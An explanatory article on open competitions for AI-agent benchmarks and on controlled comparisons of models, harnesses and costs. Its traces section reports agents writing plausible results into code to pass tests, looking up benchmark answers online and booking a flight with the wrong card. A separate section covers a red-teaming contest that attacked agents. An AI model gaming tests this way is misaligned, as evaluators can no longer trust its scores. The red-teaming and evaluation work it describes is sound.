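At least eight were existing benchmarks with a judge agent built around them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) lists SWE-bench and its variants, OSWorld, MLE-bench and Mind2Web among the standard examples of agent benchmarks. Before Phase 2 began, Berkeley RDI had described τ²-bench and CyberGym as widely used. Contestants may not have built all the judge agents, since those for τ²-bench and BrowseComp+ came from RDI Foundation.

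Two more benchmarks extended older work. According to the AgentBeats registry, the Minecraft benchmark builds on the earlier MCU benchmark and has tasks ranging from basic skills to defeating the Ender Dragon from scratch. Entropic CRMArena takes 2,140 tasks on customer records from a Salesforce benchmark and makes the conditions messier, for example by changing the database's structure. It scores agents on seven measures, including how well they recover from errors. An agent that does well on the original but fails here may have depended on tidy data, which repackaging the original unchanged wouldn't reveal.

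That leaves at most seven new benchmarks, and some of those may also be older than the contest. Build What I Mean tests whether an agent asks questions only when it needs to. The agent builds a block structure on a 9×9×9 grid from instructions that often leave something out. If two agents are equally accurate, the one that asked fewer questions ranks higher. OfficeQA has 246 tasks based on more than 89,000 scanned pages of US Treasury bulletins. The agent must find the right documents, read figures from tables and charts, and calculate a single answer that a grader can check.

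The organisers had good reasons to use familiar benchmarks. Published scores already existed for many of them, so anyone could check whether the wrapper had changed the results. Developers also care more about doing well on a test their customers have heard of. But wrapping SWE-bench Pro creates no new tasks and keeps any faulty tasks in the original.

The organisers picked the 17, so this group is a poor guide to how many of the 298 judge agents were new, but it does show which benchmarks the organisers were willing to award prizes on. By that measure, the contest did much more to spread the interface than to create benchmarks, although Phase 1 had explicitly invited teams to improve existing ones.

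### The final sprint and its winners

The first three sprints rewarded teams for doing well in a particular track, while the fourth was meant to reward breadth. To be eligible, a team had to test its agent on at least five benchmarks from at least three categories. Berkeley RDI said the judges would look at performance across benchmarks, the diversity of categories, generality, cost efficiency and technical quality.

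A team could easily meet the minimum without much breadth, for example by entering SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, NetArena, CyberGym and MLE-Bench, which span three categories but mostly call for an agent that writes and runs code. The 17 benchmarks allowed more than 6,000 qualifying sets of five, and two teams could qualify with no benchmark in common, which would have left the judges without a direct comparison between them. Berkeley RDI encouraged teams to go beyond the minimum, which made some overlap more likely, but a short compulsory list would have guaranteed it.

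The judges also wanted a single design that could adapt to different kinds of task "without benchmark-specific hardcoding or special-case lookup tables". A hardcoded agent might, for example, recognise the airline policy in τ²-bench and switch to a procedure written for those tasks. A lookup table would pair known tasks with stored answers. Either could produce a high score that doesn't measure how the agent would handle a different airline. Special-casing is easier in AgentBeats than with a fixed harness, since developers can hide it anywhere in the agent.

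The exact line between adaptation and hardcoding is hard to draw. An agent that recognises a coding task and loads coding instructions is arguably doing what the organisers asked for. Loading instructions specific to SWE-bench Pro is more doubtful. Berkeley RDI described the absence of hardcoding as a feature of a strong submission, separately from the eligibility rule, and so left the matter to the judges. The organisers could have tested generality more directly by keeping one benchmark secret until after the deadline and running every agent on it.

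Berkeley RDI published the winners of the second sprint on 13 May, and Berkeley RDI those of the third a week later.

| Sprint and track | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| 2, research | MIDS4LIFE (FieldWorkArena) and MLE-Squad (MLE-Bench) | |
| 2, τ²-bench | AgentSWE | |
| 2, computer use and web | CAReful (CAR-bench) and Entouch (OSWorld-Verified) | |
| 3, agent safety | durga-sandeep/safetyagent and Pegasus (both Pi-Bench) | |
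| 3, coding | AgentWhetters (SWE-bench Pro) | AgentSWE and Purple Terminal Agent (both Terminal-Bench 2.0) |
| 3, cybersecurity | Pegasus (CyberGym) | AgentWhetters (CyberGym) |

Three teams, AgentSWE, AgentWhetters and Pegasus, each placed in two tracks. AgentSWE's results are the most surprising because its two tracks, customer service and command-line work, have little in common. The repeat placements may mean that some designs carry over from one kind of task to another, but the teams could have entered a different agent in each track.

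The announcements gave places without scores, which makes the rankings hard to interpret. In the coding track, the judges put the leading team on SWE-bench Pro ahead of the two leading teams on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pass rates on the two benchmarks can't be compared directly, so the judges must have decided which result was more impressive. In the research track, they faced the same problem and declared a tie. By 10 June, Berkeley RDI had announced the winners of Phase 2 as a whole.

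### What the participation figures count

By 7 January 2026 more than 1,300 teams had joined, and Berkeley RDI gave the same figure on 18 February. Teams joined by filling in a form, and a team could be one person. The contest reached this total before the Phase 1 deadline, so the figure measures interest rather than finished work.

After the contest, Berkeley RDI reported that over 3,400 people from over 2,000 universities, colleges and companies had taken part in Phase 2. Liu and colleagues count 467 subject agents, or about one for every seven people. The teams may have been large, but more probably many of the 3,400 signed up and never submitted anything.

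Liu and colleagues report 298 judge agents, fewer than one for every four teams that had joined by January. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since many people drop out of free contests. But some may have left because they couldn't fit their benchmark to the interface, and the number who tried and failed would be better evidence about the design than the number who succeeded.

Even so, 298 judge agents in 12 categories are good evidence that many kinds of benchmark fit the interface. One working example is enough to show that a category can fit, so the conclusion would hold even if most entries were poor. Participants in Phase 2 also had to connect agents to judges written by others, whereas Ni and colleagues tested only their own agents.

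There is much less evidence for AgentBeats' larger promise, that any agent can take any test. The 298 judge agents and 467 subject agents could form 139,166 pairs, but these totals don't show how many pairs anyone tried. Phase 2 directed participants towards fewer than 20 benchmarks, so most of the judge agents may never have tested another team's agent.

A benchmark with a wrong answer key also counts as much toward the totals as a careful one. With fairly little work, an outside group could estimate the share of working benchmarks to within about 13 percentage points. It could pick 50 of the 298 entries at random, start each one from its published image, and check that the grader accepts a correct solution and rejects an incorrect one. Repeating the test a year later would show how many people had maintained their benchmarks.

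An outside check would be especially useful because the organisers evaluated their own contest. Xiaoyuan Liu and Dawn Song, the paper's first and last authors, presented the competition's information session, and Song co-directs Berkeley RDI. It is normal for organisers to write the first account, since they are often the only people with the full records. But they also chose what to count, and a total number of entries doesn't distinguish good entries from abandoned or duplicated ones.

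The paper's conclusion that the design works for a wide range of benchmarks is well supported. Liu and colleagues also claim that the contest and a separate case study on coding agents together show "coverage, practicality, and fidelity". The claim of fidelity, meaning agreement with scores that others have published, depends on the case study. Practicality is harder to judge from the number of entries. A better measure would be the hours that teams spent connecting their agents, compared with the time this takes with an ordinary harness.

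### Use after the contest

Benchmarks become public goods in practice only if people keep using them after the prizes are gone. The clearest examples of use after the competition are benchmarks that already had users. On 1 July Berkeley RDI reported results for a new agent-building system, OpenSage, on CyberGym, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, and highlighted an OpenAI model's progress on CyberGym. All three benchmarks had been part of the final sprint, but researchers would probably have used them anyway. In August Berkeley RDI published a long account of its summit on agentic AI that did not mention AgentBeats or the competition, but this is weak evidence of fading interest because the article was about the summit's talks.

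Among the possibly new benchmarks, CAR-bench is more encouraging because its developers were still working on it after its sprint had ended. They planned their own contest, with a leaderboard opening in May and rounds on a hidden test set on 10 and 19 July. In one track they intended to rank teams partly by pass^3, a stricter measure than a single average score. But CAR-bench had its own leaderboard and prizes, which most of the 298 judge agents probably don't have.

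## What other open competitions have produced

The AgentX–AgentBeats organisers asked people to build benchmarks and then agents. Other organisers have asked for just one of these, for attacks on agents, or for predictions of how agents will score. What outsiders can use afterwards depends mainly on what the organisers paid for and what the rules required entrants to publish.

### Prizes for benchmarks

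SafeBench, a competition for benchmarks that measure AI safety, is the closest parallel to the first phase of AgentX–AgentBeats. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, opened it on 25 March 2024 with funding from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and accepted entries until 25 February 2025. The center's *Work overview* lists three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, totalling $250,000.

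The contest covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, it drew nearly 100 submissions, and the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easily people could evaluate the measurements.

At least two of the three first prizes went to benchmarks for agents. One was AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent can do its job and stay secure under attack. Invariant Labs built it with the university ETH Zurich and had already released it and presented it at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Another was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes as a collaboration between two of the university's research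 centres.

Both teams had institutional backing and would probably have built their benchmarks without the prize, so SafeBench may have done more to draw attention to good work than to create it. A list of eight benchmarks that a panel has examined still helps someone choosing among many safety benchmarks, though none of the three criteria covered upkeep.

### Contests between agents

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs yearly contests on puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. One of its 2026 tracks uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, so an agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $850,000, but $700,000 of it goes to the first agent to score 100%, and rolls over to the next contest if no agent does. The other $150,000 is guaranteed, with $75,000 for the five best final scores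 and $75,000 for two rounds of milestone prizes.

Before entrants receive official scores on the private tests, ARC Prize requires them to publish their own code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Any code they borrow must also be open source. The same condition applies to the milestone prizes, which have deadlines on 30 June and 30 September 2026, so rivals could study the leaders' methods before the final deadline of 2 November. ARC Prize scheduled the final results for 4 December.

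ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) names three winners, who shared $37,500.

- Tufa Labs won $25,000 with The Duck, in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python code.
- Reki won $10,000 with an agent that looks at pictures of the board and replies with its next few moves.
- Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad won $2,500 with forge, a similar agent with many optional extras.

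The announcement gives no scores, but the methods are published. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its agent worse, and the best run of forge had all the extras switched off. Researchers seldom publish results like these, and the open-source rule lets others check them. Reki and Murad both started from an ARC Prize template and used the model Gemma-4-31B. A template makes it easier to enter, but probably also makes the entries more alike.

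*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 round attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The winner solved 24% of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, an older set of non-interactive puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. All the winning solutions are public.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, asked for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in well-known open-source projects. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, averaging 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal, the systems had found 22 of 59 and patched 15. The two rounds used different software, and newer language models may have helped in the final, so the improvement isn't a reliable measure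 of better design.

The finalists also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. This may be the most useful result for maintainers, but it can't be turned into a success rate because nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained. Computing and model calls in the final round cost $359,000, or about $152 per successful task.

The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The scoring formula had a large effect on who they were.

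| Team | Finding flaws | Patching them | Other points | Correct submissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 142.4 | 91% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 66.3 | 89% | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 58.5 | 44% | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 34.8 | 54% | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 33.8 | 95% | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 20.8 | 89% | 105.0 |
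| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 43% | 9.6 |

The other points were for assessing reports of flaws and for matching each flaw with its patch. DARPA gave more weight to repairs than to discoveries, so 42-b3yond-6ug came second at finding flaws but sixth overall. Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits before deductions, 227 against 220. But three teams, including Theori, were right only about half the time, and they lost 7% to 11% of their points, while the other teams lost less than 1%. The formula evidently penalised wrong submissions. Without that penalty, Theori would have come second and won $1.5 million more. A maintainer with little time for false alarms would probably agree with the penalty, but a security researcher who wants as many leads as possible might prefer Theori's system.

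Four of the seven systems were available as open source when Carney announced the results, and he scheduled the other three for release by 24 August. The test problems and data were to follow in October, once the projects' maintainers had learned of the real flaws. The delay was sensible because publishing everything at once could have exposed unfixed flaws.

MOASEI, the Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative, had a much smaller turnout. This contest tests how groups of agents make decisions when conditions such as their equipment change during the task. The 2026 edition covered wildfire fighting, cybersecurity and ride-sharing, with an extra wildfire track. Eight teams registered, but only one submitted an entry, for ride-sharing. The organisers named it the winner of that track, although they could compare it only with their own baseline methods. The other tracks produced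 no evidence about outside agents. Their environments may still be useful, but without entries they have not had the scrutiny that a contest is supposed to bring.

### A contest to attack agents

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public *red-teaming* contest, in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can find its weaknesses. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules the agent had to follow and a violation for participants to cause. The agents ran on 22 language models from eight developers, and the organisers hid the models' names from participants. They released new scenarios in four weekly waves.

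Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate in the report is higher, at 12.7%, because it counts successes per session, and a participant could try many times within one session. Neither figure is the chance that an agent will fail with an ordinary customer, because the participants were paid to make it fail.

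An AI system first judged each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government institutes. They had good reason to appeal wrongly rejected attempts but not wrongly accepted ones, so the raw count of successes may be somewhat high. The organisers used a stricter AI judge when choosing attacks for their benchmark, which should have removed some of the doubtful ones.

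That benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), contains 4,700 attacks. The organisers sampled up to five for each of the 968 combinations of 44 scenarios and 22 models, so the maximum was 4,840. At least 940 combinations must therefore have supplied an attack. This limit stops the most popular targets from dominating the benchmark.

The organisers then ran ART on 19 models. Most had been in the contest, and some of the attacks had already worked on them, so high success rates were partly to be expected. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which is more informative because neither model had been in the contest. The organisers planned to publish test cases but keep the leaderboard private, and to add attacks from future contests.

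The ranking rules also affected this contest. Gray Swan ranked people by how many different scenario-and-model combinations they had broken, then by speed. The top five tied at 924, which is 44 × 21, so they had probably run out of targets, and speed alone decided their order. The person in fourth place won the most money, $9,262.44, because the contest had several other prizes, including some for being first to break a target.

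### A contest to predict scores

Running agents is expensive, so it would be useful to predict how an agent will do on a task without running it. Stanford's AI Measurement Science group (AIMS) held a contest on this from 1 September to 30 November 2026, described in its *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*. Entrants submitted code that took a description of an AI system and a task and returned the probability that the system had done the task correctly. The organisers held recorded results they had never released. They counted the same model in two harnesses as two systems.

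They used the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. An entry that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. But suppose a system passes 80% of its tasks. An entry that answers 0.8 every time scores

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

without any idea of which tasks are hard. A score of 0.20 for that system would beat the organisers' simplest baseline and still be worse than knowing only its average. To save anyone the cost of a test, an entry has to do clearly better than 0.16.

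The organisers offered the top teams a workshop presentation instead of money, and every team that submitted an entry became eligible for authorship of a joint paper. The ten best teams had to release their code to appear in the final ranking. From 1 December, the organisers set aside time to review the leading entries and write up the results. The public training data will remain useful to anyone working on the problem.

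### How rules change what a contest measures

Organisers limit the number of submissions so that teams can't use the scoring system to find the answers by trial and error. A daily limit does little to prevent this in a long contest. The *Official Competition Rules* of the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 contest for agents that play Pokémon, allowed five submissions a day from 11 July to 31 October, or more than 500 in all. They also let each team choose only one final entry, which is a stronger protection than the daily limit, provided that the organisers judge the final entries by new runs.

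Limits on computing power restrict which systems can enter. Each entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest gets nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, and must include its model's weights, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). These rules exclude hosted models. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7%, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, comes from a separate test that cost $26,000. The contest measures what people can do with open models on modest hardware, so its winning score is weak evidence of how well the best available systems perform.

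A cap can also change the order of the entries. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), by a team that entered the contest, compares agents on the public games. With 1,000 actions per game, a simple exploring agent cleared the first level in 32% of runs and the team's own agent in 46%. With 380 actions, the figures were 13% and 40%. The shorter limit almost doubled the gap, from 14 percentage points to 27, because the simple agent needs more time to explore. In the ARC-AGI-2 track, the rules allow two attempts at each puzzle, but *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that the 12-hour limit leaves one mid-sized model about 62,000 tokens per puzzle input, which is enough for one long attempt but not two.

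These limits have advantages too. People without much money can compete, and requiring downloadable weights avoids the problem of hosted models changing. The cap also seems to have had little effect on progress in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) found that progress on a separate leaderboard, with 1,000 times the computing budget, closely tracked progress in the contest. That result comes from the first version of the puzzles, so it may not hold for the games.

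Another protection is to keep the final test hidden. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* bases the public standings on one hidden set and chooses the winners on another, each with 120 tasks according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. A security contest on AgentBeats gave entrants 10 scenarios to practise on and held back 21 for scoring, as *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports. But a hidden test can be too small. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* used three private games in 2025, and its winner beat the runner-up by 12.58% to 6.71%. With so few games, one that happened to suit the winner could account for much of the lead.

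Requiring code to be released lets others check and reuse a winning method, but it may mean the prize doesn't go to the best system. In the 2024 ARC Prize contest, the best score was 55.5%, while the first-prize winner scored 53.5%. The likeliest explanation is that a stronger team chose to keep its code private. The PokéAgent Challenge reduced this risk by requiring winners to give their code to the organisers and only encouraging them to publish it, but outsiders then depend on the organisers to check the result.

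### Why a winning score is usually too high

Suppose every entry in a contest can solve 20% of all possible tasks of a certain kind, and the organisers test them on 120 such tasks. Each score will typically miss 20% by about 3.7 points (the standard error). The organisers announce the highest score, which almost always belongs to a lucky entry. If the entries' successes are independent, the best score will average about 26% with 10 entries, 30% with 100 and just over 32% with 1,000. The winner's expected score on new tasks would still be 20%.

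The independence assumption exaggerates the effect, because entries that share a template and a model tend to solve the same tasks, so 100 entries give fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score. The bias is also smaller when one entry really is much better than the rest. In 2025 the ARC Prize winner scored 24.03% and the runner-up 16.53%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain that gap, though it may still have raised the winning score a little.

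A hidden final test removes only part of the selection bias. It stops a team from trying 100 versions and reporting the luckiest, but if 1,000 teams each submit one final entry, the organisers still choose the highest of 1,000 scores. Stanford AIMS tests each submission on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded results, so entrants can't tune their code to one fixed set. But different entries then face different tasks, which adds another source of luck unless the final scoring uses the same draw for everyone. The simplest remedy for the selection bias is to run the winning entry again on tasks that weren't used to choose it and publish both scores. This needs far fewer new tasks and runs than retesting every entry.

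### Effort, sampling and upkeep

Contests are a good way to gather ideas and effort that one research group couldn't supply. Few groups could employ 2,000 people to attack agents for a month. The $171,800 prize pool came to less than $3 per successful attack, and participants had good reason to look for weaknesses the organisers had missed. Carney's 18 real flaws are a similar gain. Evidence from contests is strongest when a single example settles the question. For instance, one successful attack proves that an agent can fail.

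Open competitions are much worse at measuring how common something is, because entrants spend their time where they can win. Only one of the teams that registered for MOASEI submitted anything, and attackers in the red-teaming contest had no reason to behave like ordinary customers. A model added late may also look weaker than it is, because participants have had time to improve their methods. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives this warning about OpenAI's o3. To estimate how often agents fail in normal use, researchers would need to sample tasks from real work and decide in advance how many times to run each.

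Competitions also do little for upkeep, because most prizes reward a finished entry. A yearly contest provides some, since its organisers need a working test each time, and ART's planned additions from future contests would keep its attacks current. But organisers may find it easier to replace a benchmark than to repair it. ARC Prize has made 2026 the last year of its official contest on ARC-AGI-2, and anyone who still uses those puzzles will have less help. A prize for benchmarks could hold back part of the money for a year. SafeBench, for example, could have paid $30,000 of each first prize at once and the other $20,000 after an outsider had installed the benchmark, run it and confirmed that its authors were still correcting errors.

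## Controlled comparisons of models, harnesses and cost

A controlled comparison changes only the model, the harness or the spending and holds the other two fixed, whereas a contest ranks complete entries. Researchers who run controlled comparisons find that changing the harness can change a score as much as changing the model does. They also find that the effect of one often depends on the other, in which case no fixed share of the score can be attributed to the model.

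### Five reasons why scores did not match

In the 2024 paper *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues compared the costs of coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. LATS, an agent that searches through alternative solutions, cost over 50 times as much as their simple retrying baseline, with no clear gain in accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared such an agent with this baseline, although many researchers believed that planning and self-criticism explained the agents' success.

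When they tried to reproduce published results, they identified five causes of trouble:

1. Scoring scripts assume a particular kind of agent. Developers of other kinds have to write their own scripts, and their scores may then not be comparable.
2. Researchers reuse benchmarks that were meant for plain language models. Three HumanEval problems lack the example tests that many agents need. Two teams dropped those problems and a third wrote the missing tests, while leaderboard sites listed results from different versions together.
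3. Agents cost so much to run that developers rarely repeat a test. Many published scores were higher than the best of five runs by Kapoor and colleagues.
4. Environments have side effects. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, includes a copy of Reddit that limits how often a user can post, so posting tasks fail more often when they run one after another.
5. Without a standard way to run the tests, bugs go unnoticed. The developers of LATS and of a web agent called STeP had counted some failures as successes, and had left out one task and eight tasks respectively.

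These errors tended to inflate scores. A shared evaluation harness can remove most of them, though agents would still be expensive to run. Kapoor and several of his co-authors later built such a harness.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation harness that only requires an agent's developer to provide one Python function, which takes a task and returns a response. The harness starts the agent in its own environment, records every model call and its price, and passes the response to the benchmark's scoring procedure. It can use hundreds of rented virtual machines at once, which shortens a test from weeks to hours. A translation layer gives models from different providers the same interface, so a researcher can change the model without changing anything else.

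Keeping everything else the same was difficult. Several harnesses broke when OpenAI withdrew an option they relied on. The translation layer did not at first support reasoning for GPT-5, and some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name. Anyone looking only at the scores could have mistaken any of these problems for a weak model.

The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. A full test cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, which covers data analysis, but over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the test to cost about $20,000.

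Before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. Most earlier comparisons of the models therefore also compared harnesses. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* describes how, as a result, readers find different scores for the same model on the same benchmark and can't tell why.

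### What changing the harness did

Kapoor and colleagues ran the models on three benchmarks, using both a general-purpose harness and one made for each benchmark. They discarded the specialised harness for τ-bench because, after paying for the runs, they discovered that its worked examples included real test tasks. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. The first result is weak evidence on its own, because a fair coin gives 9 or more heads in 12 throws about 7% of the time, but luck is a poor explanation for the second. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

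On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, a harness that works from screenshots. GPT-5 in SeeAct scored about two points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and cost $171, compared with $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of how much the harness affects cost. But the two agents also used different models with different prices, so the ninefold gap can't be attributed to the harness alone.

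A cleaner example came later, from CORE-Bench. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.5's improvement on that benchmark combined the effects of a new harness and repairs to the grader. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the HAL team separates the two. Moving the model from the team's own harness, CORE-Agent, to Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and the repairs then raised it to 95%. The team also gives results for three other models, without the repairs.

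| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Of the four models, Opus 4.1 scores highest in CORE-Agent and lowest in Claude Code. Replacing it with Opus 4.5 lowers the score by 9 points in CORE-Agent and raises it by about 36 in Claude Code. The effect of switching to the newer model depends on the harness, so these figures don't give a single value for it.

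The HAL team isn't sure what caused the reversal. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without those instructions would help distinguish the two explanations.

The best agent for one kind of work may be a poor choice for another. *ADK Arena* (2026) compares five coding agents on three benchmarks. OpenCode came first on SWE-bench with 76%, but last on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, with 18%. GitHub's Copilot scored 74% and 58% on the same two benchmarks. On τ²-bench, the agents barely differed, with all five scoring between 46% and 48%. *Read Paper Write Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tests four harnesses and four models on reproducing 48 social science papers from their methods and data. Performance again varied substantially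 with the model, the harness and the paper.

### More reasoning, not always more accuracy

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write for themselves before acting. Kapoor and colleagues say in their summary that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. Their detailed results support a weaker claim, that higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

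Even without ties, 21 out of 36 would be weak evidence of a difference. If effort had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, higher effort would do worse in at least 21 comparisons about 20% of the time. The study is reasonable evidence that more reasoning often didn't help, but weak evidence that it hurt. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is little for a long task, and newer models may make better use of a larger allowance.

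### Reading a cost-accuracy frontier

Plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost shows which agents are worth considering. An agent is on the *cost-accuracy frontier* if no other option is at least as accurate for less money, or more accurate for the same money. HAL's version also counts mixtures of agents as options, since a company can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another.

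Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) ran every model in the same harness, Terminus 2. These were its top five models in June 2026.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier of these five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 73.2% | $1.82 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | $0.88 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.5% | $0.98 | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4% | $1.19 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.4% | $0.52 | Yes |

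Opus 4.7 is not on the frontier because Opus 4.8 is both cheaper and more accurate. Opus 4.8 stays on the frontier because it solves one percentage point more tasks than a mix of other models would at the same cost, about $0.88 a task. That mix, with 72% of tasks sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28% to GPT 5.5, would solve 69.0%.

The frontier also shows how much extra accuracy costs. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.8 costs $0.36 more per task and solves 2.6 more tasks per hundred, or about $14 for each additional task solved. Moving from Opus 4.8 to GPT 5.5 costs about $30 for each additional task solved. A company that would pay a programmer $20 to do the same task by hand should therefore choose Opus 4.8.

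With only 89 tasks, though, the three-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 is about three tasks, and another run could easily reverse it. The difference in cost is probably more stable.

Token prices are a poor substitute for measured costs. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs 25% less per token than Gemini 3.1 Pro but cost more than twice as much per task for the same score.

In the HAL study, the most expensive run was on the frontier of cost and accuracy in only one of nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a very cheap model, was on it in seven. An agent that solves few tasks can still be on the frontier if no other agent costs as little, so Gemini 2.0 Flash isn't necessarily a good choice for those seven kinds of work. Buyers can use the frontier to rule out poor value, but they still have to decide how much accuracy their work requires.

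Princeton University's *HAL* website lists the same score, 9.2%, on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, for o3 in a harness with tools and o4-mini in a much simpler one. The o3 agent cost $111.11 to run and the o4-mini agent cost $1.74.

Dollar figures also go out of date, as when the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends publishing token counts alongside costs so that readers can recalculate the costs at current prices. The choice of unit can also affect the comparison. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars.

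The same 2024 paper showed that a developer can cut costs without changing the model. On HotPotQA, where a system must find several Wikipedia articles to answer a question, the researchers searched for prompts that used fewer worked examples. Running costs fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks.

### What the traces revealed

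Kapoor and colleagues also searched 1,634 traces from three benchmarks to find out why agents failed. They used Docent, a tool in which language models look for chosen kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle in the harness or the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle may not have caused the failure, since agents often recover from errors. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, even successful runs almost always contained a failed tool call. Still, a failure after a browser crash is weak evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

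Some harnesses gave agents instructions that contradicted the benchmark's. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent is supposed to return a blank answer if it can't find the information, but the harness instructions were to return an answer and mark a separate field "false". Some models therefore wrote an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong, which would have looked like the model's failure in a table of scores.

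The traces also gave reason to discount some successes. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests, and in eight cases on AssistantBench an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents made mistakes that would be serious outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card, but a pass rate counts these the same as giving up on the task.

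Agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because easier tasks are also easier to check.

### The AgentBeats coding study

HAL's evaluation harness and AgentBeats both separate the agent from the benchmark, but AgentBeats puts a judge agent between them. The judge agent could change the scores, for example by wording an instruction differently. Liu and colleagues therefore used their case study on coding agents to compare the scores they obtained through judge agents with scores that were already public. The benchmarks appear to have been SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DevEval.

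They conclude that the agentified tests preserve fidelity with the public record. How strongly the results support this depends on how close the scores were and how many times each agent ran. If task difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, two single runs of one agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 could differ by up to 12 points by chance, at the usual 95% level, even if the judge agent works correctly. Comparing averages of four runs each would halve that margin.

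Published scores are also an imperfect standard, because the agent, the model version or the time limit may have changed since. A stricter check would run the same agent both in the original evaluation harness and through the judge agent within the same week. Shi and colleagues did a similar check for Harbor's adapters.

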